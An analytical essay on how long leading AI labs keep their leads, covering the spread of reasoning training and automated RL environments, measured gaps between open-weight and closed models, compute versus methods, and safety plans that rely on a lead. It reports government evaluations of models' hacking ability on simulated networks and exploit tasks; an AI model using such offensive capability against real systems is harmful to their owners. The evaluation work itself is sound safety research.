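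| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Grok 3 mini | xAI | 19 February 2025 | 160 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

OpenAI's work on the technique began well before o1-preview. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q\* that could solve school mathematics problems. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the company had renamed the project Strawberry, a name the press later linked to o1. If Q\* already used the same kind of training, *d*₁ was about ten months. DeepSeek had also been using its version for a while. Its December 2024 report on V3 describes using a model from the R1 series to write training examples.

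DeepSeek released its preview about a year after the first Reuters report on Q\*. That gap is a rough measure of the lag, because Q\* may have been something simpler and DeepSeek may have had a working model long before its preview.

DeepSeek had already published GRPO in a paper on RL for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. It might well have arrived at R1 without o1, though perhaps later. Release dates can't settle this, because they can look the same whether a lab copied a rival or reached the same idea independently a few months later.

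Anthropic comes last in the table, but *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports a word-of-mouth claim that the company had reasoning models working about two weeks after o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic took another five months to release one.

Using the technique at full scale may have taken Anthropic longer still. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. (That date comes from a fitted trend and is five months before o1-preview, so it can only be approximate.)

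The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026 that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's scores began a similar acceleration only in late 2025. The writer suspects that large-scale RL for reasoning caused both accelerations and reached Anthropic a year or more later.

The evaluation group METR instead attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts that share below half and attributes more of the acceleration to computing power for experiments. The index has few data points per lab, and a change of slope doesn't identify its cause, so nostalgebraist's reading is only a possibility. If it is right, Anthropic took two weeks to get the technique working, five months to sell it and more than a year to get its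 full benefit.

### Automated environment building

The record for environment building is a series of reports, most describing a somewhat different method. The first three dates come from Epoch AI's catalogue of models.

| Model | Release | Months after Kimi K2 | What the lab reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | – | Models simulate tools and users; RL in real and synthetic environments |
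| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 4.7 | An agent builds environments, tasks and checking programs |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 7.1 | New algorithms for asynchronous agent RL |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 12.2 | RL on agent tasks, which software generates according to an outside commentary |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | About 14 | DeepSeek trains a model to write tasks; other agents inspect and repair them |

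DeepSeek-V3.2 came out 4.7 months after Kimi K2, and R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview. Moonshot published its recipe and OpenAI did not, but release dates are too coarse to show whether this sped up the follow-up by a few weeks. A lab that releases a major model every four or five months could copy a method in three weeks and still appear to be four months behind.

DeepSeek may also have learned little from Moonshot. Kimi K2's simulated tools were models, whereas DeepSeek's agent wrote real databases and programs, and DeepSeek could have started this work before July 2025. GLM-5 is in the table mainly because its RL algorithms help labs use such environments at scale. GLM-5 is weaker evidence that Z.ai copied anyone's way of building them.

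Closed labs were training models in RL environments before Kimi K2. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained Deep Research with RL on browsing tasks, and in May that it had trained the model behind Codex with RL on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. It did not disclose in either announcement how much of the environment building was automated. Kimi K2 comes first in the table because Moonshot published its pipeline, but OpenAI may have had a similar one months earlier.

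The technique also kept changing. A lab that reproduced V3.2's trip planner in September 2026 would have caught up to where DeepSeek was nine months earlier, but by then DeepSeek had moved on to training a model to write tasks. Nobody can yet say how long that newer lead will last. Counting only the leads that have ended makes the typical lead look shorter than it is.

### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

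Several organisations have measured how long models from one group take to match the capabilities of another group's models. Their estimates for 2026 range from four to eight months.

| Measured by | Comparison | Kind of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | Five fields, some private tests | About 8 months |
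| AISI, mid-2026 | Two open-weight models and leading closed models | Cyber attacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and leading closed models | Cyber attacks | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI calculated its four-month figure day by day, from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and looked back for the last date on which the best model in the world wasn't significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the average gap grew to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's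 main score to be higher. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months using Epoch's method at the time.

The starting point for the count makes a large difference. Take three models from Epoch's data:

- GPT-5, a closed model released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0.
- Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5.
- Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6.

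By these scores alone, K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's method counts from the release of the first model to score higher than K2.6, which was Gemini 3 Pro, and gives a gap of five months. Counting from GPT-5's release instead gives more than eight months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measures a lead from the release date of the model that was matched. It judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. This choice of starting date probably explains some of the difference between the two organisations' headline figures.

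CAISI's scoring method borrows from school testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Each model *i* has an ability *θ*ᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, these scores imply that Opus 4.6 would solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

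V4 Pro's lag depends heavily on the test. It beat Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on one set of competition mathematics problems, and nearly tied on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But it scored 46% against 63% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and 44% against 60% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages. The lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gives each of its five fields equal weight, so the single set of abstract puzzles counted as much as all three mathematics tests combined.

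On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a rival in AI, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and its private tests are harder to prepare for. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) finds closed models more robust and more generally useful than open ones with the same scores.

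The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also tested the models on simulated company networks. In one of these, "The Last Ones", a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed by different amounts on different tests. On AISI's short tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on a general index compiled by Artificial Analysis. Long attacks on the networks require planning and recovery from mistakes over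 many steps, which may be harder to learn from a rival's answers or from public tasks. However, AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The trend is unclear. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its newer figure of 4 to 7 months suggests they were catching up. But GLM-5.2 had only matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded, in April. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months, using a newer Z.ai model and different tests.

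Kimi K3's results in July were similarly mixed. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Fable 5, a model only five weeks older, on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In a joint test by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), K3 was well behind the best US models. In "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. On 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. The institutes didn't estimate from these results how many months K3 was behind.

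Most of these figures compare open-weight with closed models, and only CAISI's directly compares Chinese with US models. In 2026 the two comparisons were nearly the same because the strongest open-weight models came from China. They could differ if Chinese labs stopped releasing the weights of their best models, and Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed.

These gaps don't measure how long a particular technique took to spread. A Chinese lab may understand a method but lack the chips to use it at the same scale, or it may match a score partly by distillation without having the method.

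### Models that labs keep to themselves

Outsiders can only compare models they can use. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's record of pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any RL. The charts include three internal models Anthropic had not released, dated August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

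The August model had therefore gone unreleased for more than three months. If a Chinese lab matched a public Claude model seven months after its release, the lab would trail Anthropic's best work by seven months plus the time Anthropic had held that model back. The Chinese lab may also delay its releases, which would offset part of that extra time.

OpenAI had published its own loss record two weeks earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist acknowledged that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. But no one can use them to calculate OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in months, because OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own private codebase, and Anthropic presumably had to use something else.

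### Computing power or better methods

A lab can lead because it has better methods or because it has more computing power. Only the first kind of lead disappears when methods spread. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of lead using the training compute and benchmark scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

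The benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. If *y* is a model's score as a fraction, after a correction for guessing, the team fitted the equation

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + 0.789 log₁₀(*C*) + *δ*ₜ + *ν*ⱼ + *ε*

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. On the right, *C* is the number of calculations used in training, and *δ*ₜ depends only on when the model came out, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term *ν*ⱼ, which the team calls the "secret sauce", depends on the developer. The remainder, *ε*, is specific to the model.

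The equation makes it possible to express better methods as an equivalent amount of compute. Ten times the compute raises log₁₀(*C*) by 1 and so adds 0.789 to the log-odds. Models from the last third of the period had 0.692 higher log-odds than models from the first third with the same compute and the same kind of developer. The compute needed for the same improvement is

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5 times as much

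Adding 0.789 × log₁₀(7.5) ≈ 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, so a model that would have scored 50% in early 2023 would score about 67% using late-2024 methods and the same compute.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer explained about 14%, and nearly half was specific to individual models. Compute mattered much more for the best models. The team calculated that it accounted for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. The abstract rounds these figures to 80–90%.

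It is easier to see what this means from the improvement between those two models, from 30.2% to 84.6%.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which, according to this analysis, was more than enough to explain its whole gain over the older model. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. Better methods mattered more for small models, and the compute that a major developer needed to reach a score of about 15% fell roughly 50-fold.

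### Weak points in the MIT result

The compute figures come from a formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens. For closed models such as GPT-4.5, both numbers are outside estimates from a single website, which put the total at about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5, so that particular error would not overturn the conclusion.

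Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates. DeepSeek V3 then became the best model, and compute still appeared to be the largest source of improvement, at +1.5. But their compute figure for V3, 10^25.8, is what the formula gives if it counts all 671 billion parameters. V3 uses only 37 billion per token, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 19 times lower. With Epoch's figure, compute would contribute about +0.5 of the 1.8 improvement that the scores imply. This correction is approximate because it leaves the rest of the equation unchanged, but it shifts much of the estimated improvement from compute to method.

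The size of the compute effect is also uncertain. When the team fitted the equation to only major developers' larger models, ten times the compute added 0.467 instead of 0.789. The increase in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would then contribute about 1.7 of the 2.5, and shared progress would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about 51 instead of 7.5. These numbers are less certain because this version uses only 61 models, but those models are the closest to the frontier.

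Developer effects, as the paper defines them, include high-quality datasets and teacher models as well as engineering skill. NVIDIA and Microsoft have the highest effects, at around 60 times the efficiency of small developers. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on synthetic text that larger models had written.

NVIDIA made Minitron 4B, the study's example of an efficient small model, by shrinking a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The study's compute figure matches the training on those 94 billion tokens alone. Training the original model took roughly 300 times as much compute. Some of the apparent improvement in method therefore comes from compute the developer had already used to train a different model.

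The developer effects for the closed labs are very imprecise. OpenAI is estimated to be about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the standard error is so large that the data are consistent with anything from a fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The study therefore can't show whether OpenAI had better methods than its rivals. It also assumes that each developer's advantage stayed constant for two and a half years, so a lead that lasted six months would be averaged out.

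The study's most important limitation is that it leaves out reasoning models. Its data don't include the compute these models use while answering, and the team excluded ten of them, including o1. With those models included, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. In mathematics, where labs can check answers automatically, shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times the compute, and developer effects also mattered somewhat more.

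### Kaplan's opposing account

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a fortieth of the MIT study's figure for GPT-4.5, which the 2026 Claude models far surpass. Either the figure for GPT-4.5 is much too high or methods have improved enormously since, and probably both.

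The total includes both pre-training and RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

Kaplan adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. This matters for the MIT study because, in its equation, overestimating a lab's compute by a factor of ten makes the lab look ten times less efficient than it is. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. These are a company's statements about itself, but they aren't simply advertising, because Anthropic also wants the US to lower the compute threshold for regulating models to 10²⁵ FLOPs, which by its own account would affect it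 more than most other developers.

The two accounts also cover different periods. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR finds that pre-training loss began to fall faster after the MIT data end. On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The loss measures pre-training alone, so RL environments can't be the direct cause of the faster fall. A trend fitted to models from before March 2025 may be a poor guide to what separates labs now.

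Even if Kaplan is right, labs with more chips keep an advantage. Researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work, and this doesn't appear in the figure for the final training run. Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of progress in methods is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Under this formula, a lab with equally good researchers and ten times the computing power for experiments would improve its methods 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, and Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

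Some methods also work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A lab with few chips could copy such a design correctly as soon as it was published and still gain little from it.

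## Whether a mature pipeline gives a lasting lead

Suppose two labs have the same chips and equally good researchers, but the first has spent two years building tasks, graders and the software to run them. The second lab's chance of catching up depends on how much of a model's ability comes from that work, and how much of the work the second lab would have to repeat.

### The case for a lasting lead

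People who expect a mature pipeline to give a lasting lead argue that gains now come mainly from data and environments, and that rivals never see them. They add that a lab's users keep supplying it with new tasks, and that its stronger models build better ones.

The best evidence for the claim about data is DeepSeek's statement that essentially all of its latest post-training gains came from better data and environments rather than new algorithms. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* adds that improving data and environments is currently far more productive than inventing new post-training algorithms.

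This wasn't a controlled comparison, though. V4.1-Flash also started from a better base model than V4-Flash, with 552 billion parameters in its main network instead of 284 billion. Before any post-training, it scored 79.4% on HumanEval, a programming test, against 69.5% for the older base model. DeepSeek increased the number of RL attempts too, and its charts show scores rising as RL continues. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the better base model and more computing. DeepSeek acknowledges that much larger models are still ahead on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

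Beren Millidge of the open-model company Zyphra discussed the role of data in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a September episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to 张's Chinese summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he thinks that mid-training on synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state after RL. If so, data matters even more than the attention to RL suggests. But a rival can reproduce reasoning text more easily than a working environment, because an open-weight model can generate the text.

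Brendan Foody, chief executive of the supplier Mercor, strongly supports the claim that training material stays private. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he calls data "often the most differentiating factor" in a company's AI strategy and describes teams that work exclusively for one customer. Foody profits when companies believe this, and Sequoia invests in start-ups that want such an advantage. But in the same talk, Foody says that Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on datasets it sells to several customers, because ten labs shouldn't each have to build their own. Even if the leader's tasks stay private, a rival needs only tasks that teach the same skill.

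Partnerships with software companies may be harder to copy. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's work with Benchling on biology software and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. They think such partners often help build environments or tasks, though the terms aren't public. A rival can imitate Shopify's website but lacks Shopify's knowledge of where real orders go wrong. Software companies can also refuse access. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

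Usage records could give a company a self-reinforcing lead, because each failure can become a new task. A competitor without users can't improve its model this way. O'Neill's example was Cursor, which makes a programming tool. In 张's account of the example, Cursor tests its model on an internal benchmark every five hours and releases the new version if it has improved.

However, O'Neill also said that after hundreds of small updates, both SFT and on-policy distillation make a model lose general abilities. RL does less damage but adds little new knowledge. Millidge expects any base model to eventually stop improving with further training, which is why labs train new ones. A lab can reuse its stored failures for the next model, but it has to pay for the training again.

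A lab may not need a huge number of users. The employees and partners who supply DeepSeek's working sessions are far fewer than ChatGPT's users. In his December 2025 essay *What are we scaling?*, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that earlier self-reinforcing advantages, such as chat users and synthetic data, had done very little to reduce competition between labs. He suspected that hiring, gossip or reverse engineering had cancelled them out.

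A lab with a better model might use it to build better tasks, and DeepSeek has trained a model to do this. Foody thinks this approach has limited use. He says a model asked to write the marking criteria for its own mistakes might get half of them right and half wrong, which is too noisy for training. He makes exceptions for mathematics, some coding, and cybersecurity, where one agent can attack while another defends. DeepSeek's experience fits these exceptions, since a program could check most of the tasks it describes. In law or slide design, a lab with a stronger model may still need experts, and its competitors can hire experts too.

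### The case for rapid erosion

The opposing case starts with the fact that labs can buy tasks. Foody says that some frontier labs buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, and gives $2,000 as an example price. At that price, one such order would cost $100 million, about Mercor's entire average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026. So either most of these tasks cost much less or orders of that size are recent.

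Small purchases can help as well. Mercor trained Z.ai's GLM-4.7 on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computing, which raised the model's score on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. The computing cost roughly $280 per task, while the tasks themselves would cost $3.6 million at $2,000 each. Mercor ran this test on its own benchmark, so the result is partly an advertisement, though Foody reports gains on other benchmarks. It suggests that a company starting from an open-weight model can buy a large improvement in one field, but it doesn't show that the company could reach the frontier in every field at once.

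A leader's stock of tasks also loses value as models outgrow it. Foody expects agents to need tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours, and simulated colleagues to work with. He roughly estimates that people say 60% or 70% of their work involves others, while only about 1% of tests measure this. A lab with a large collection of ten-hour solo tasks would have to start on the new kind at nearly the same time as its rivals. Patel's essay raises the possibility that models will soon learn on the job as people do. Teaching them Excel or web browsing in advance would then have been pointless, and the collection would lose most of its value.

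This wear hurts the leader more than it hurts a follower with a weaker model. But the leader keeps the staff and software that made the old tasks, which may let it produce the next kind of task sooner.

Public models also help followers. Foody says that any model weaker than Kimi K3 can learn from tasks that K3 writes, so each strong open-weight release makes it cheaper for others to build a pipeline. Schulman, however, complains that open-weight models all write like Claude because so many of their developers distill it. Copying a model's tasks and answers can help a follower nearly match it, but the follower still has to find the next improvement itself.

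The last argument is that followers lack computing power more than know-how. Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, takes this view of the contest between the US and China in *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations. Spending figures also support this argument. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, while the environment budget that Anthropic reportedly discussed was a little over $1 billion a year.

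If followers are held back mainly by a lack of computing power, the pipeline isn't the main source of the lead, but the lead may still last. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue pays for chips, and a good pipeline makes those chips more useful, because without suitable tasks a lab would waste much of its RL computing. The lab with more chips therefore gets more out of the same tasks, even if its rival has copied them all.

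These arguments are easier to reconcile if a lab's lead comes from how fast it produces new tasks and methods rather than from how many it already has. No single task or method stays secret for long, but a lab can stay ahead as long as it produces new ones at least as fast as its rivals copy them.

### A lead with a fixed lag

A simple model shows how much such a lead is worth. Let the leader's capability at time *t* be *C*₀ exp(*kt*), where *k* is the growth rate. Suppose that a follower reproduces everything the leader does after a fixed lag *L*, so that its capability is *C*₀ exp(*k*(*t* − *L*)). Dividing one by the other gives

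leader / follower = exp(*kL*)

"Capability" can be any measure that grows by a constant percentage each year, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. If it doubles every year, *k* is ln 2, or about 0.69. With a lag of six months, the ratio is exp(0.35) ≈ 1.41, so the leader is 41% ahead.

If growth becomes twice as fast for both labs, so that capability doubles every six months, the ratio rises to exp(0.69) = 2. The leader now has twice the follower's capability, even though the follower is still exactly six months behind and copies as well as before.

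| Growth rate compared with yearly doubling | Leader's ratio with a six-month lag | Lag that would keep the ratio at 1.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1.41 | 6 months |
| 1.3 times | 1.57 | 4.6 months |
| 1.9 times | 1.93 | 3.2 months |
| 3 times | 2.83 | 2 months |

Yearly doubling is only an example, and real lags vary by technique. The most important assumption is that the follower also copies whatever made the leader faster. If it can't, the lag grows. If the leader begins doubling every six months while the follower, six months behind, continues to double every year, then after one year the leader has quadrupled and the follower has only doubled. The ratio between them has risen from 1.41 to 2.83, and the follower has just reached the level the leader passed nine months earlier.

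### Whether better environments could cause a jump

A breakthrough in environment building might suddenly speed up one lab's progress, but Ryan Greenblatt argued against expecting this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025). He was responding to the view that labs had so far scaled up RL with poor environments, and that good ones would soon make progress much faster than the existing trend.

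Greenblatt replied that better environments were already part of the trend. He thought they had driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and expected this to continue. A smooth trend consists of many advances that each look enormous to the people working on them, and it would slow down without new ones. Labs that move staff onto environments take those people from other work that was probably almost as valuable. In the model above, better environments help maintain *k* but don't suddenly raise it.

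He also wrote that progress could speed up if models started building their own environments. He expected the effect to be gradual, because models would be able to help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. He guessed that it might be about three years before models could build high-quality new kinds of environment mostly by themselves.

Greenblatt also expects that, compared with other algorithmic improvements, improvements in making training data will carry over less well to models built several years later. A lab that is best at building environments in 2026 may therefore get only a small advantage from that skill in 2029.

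Some of Greenblatt's expectations now look too cautious. About a year after he wrote, DeepSeek was producing coding tasks in batches, using agents to design, inspect and repair them. Overall progress at one leading lab has also sped up by more than he expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. The faster progress doesn't refute his argument about environments, because it may have another cause.

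### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and reading internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

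This estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from AI's help with research. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Those factors could include better environments, though the published evidence isn't enough to confirm this.

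Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures who directs the work, so it can't be converted directly into a speed-up. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Schulman says that even a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because other parts of the work still slow things down.

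If Anthropic's growth is 1.9 times as fast and rivals still copy everything within six months, its lead in the example above grows from 1.41 to 1.93. When METR included models from all developers, however, it found a speed-up of only 1.4 times, which could mean that rivals are not keeping up. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

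AI assistance can also shorten the lag, since a follower can use a strong public model to rebuild a rival's technique. If the same tools double the growth rate and halve the lag, *kL* stays the same and so does the ratio. The lag seems unlikely to shrink that much, because a follower still needs time for a new training run and has to work with public models while the leader uses stronger unreleased ones.

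Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's report shows that it thinks written information can help rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removals, which Anthropic said were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers", covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic would have little reason to hide these if its advantage lay only in a huge collection of tasks. By its own judgement, then, at least part of its lead is knowledge that rivals could use if they read it.

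The secrecy also makes the size of the lead harder to judge. Competitors and governments had only the public version of Anthropic's August report, which said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks that those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

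### Plans that spend a lead on safety

Some safety plans depend on a leading lab slowing down before its models become too dangerous and using the time to make them safer. In an October 2025 post on plans for misalignment risk, Greenblatt described a plan in which the leading company uses much of its lead this way, without serious government involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument about countries in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that keeping advanced chips from autocracies would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully.

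According to StationLM's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models*, Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted the podcast episode with Schneider, objects that if one side tries to be slow and safe without making the others do the same, the threat from the others increases. Brinsa writes that by September 2026, Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

Under the lag model, a lab that leads by six months and stops for three will lead by three months afterwards, if its rival continues at the same pace. If it stops for six months, it has no lead left. Faster growth doesn't lengthen the time available, but it does make the remaining lead a larger gap in capability. When capability doubles every six months, a lab with a three-month lead has 1.41 times its rival's capability. Mallaby's objection is therefore strongest against a pause that lasts longer than the lag,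 or whose planners have overestimated the lag.

A lab can easily overestimate its lead, because the measured gaps of four to eight months mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, and its nearest rival may be another closed lab with unreleased models. If the story that Anthropic rebuilt o1's method in two weeks is true, a lab that counted on months of delay could lose its lead in a technique before its safety work had properly begun.

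The model may also overestimate how much a pause would set the leader back. A follower that depends on the leader's ideas, models and former staff will slow down as it catches up, because it has less left to copy. This would help the leader only if its rivals mainly imitate it rather than make the same discoveries independently.

The effect of a pause also depends on what the lab stops doing. If it stops releasing models but continues to train them, it keeps its lead and gives rivals less to study, but it is still building the systems that the plan was supposed to delay. If it stops training, its unused tasks gradually lose their value while rivals build or buy their own. After the pause, a lab with ten times its rival's computing power could pull ahead again even if the rival had copied its methods, but a lab whose only advantage was its pipeline would have to find new tasks and methods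 faster than a rival that had caught up.
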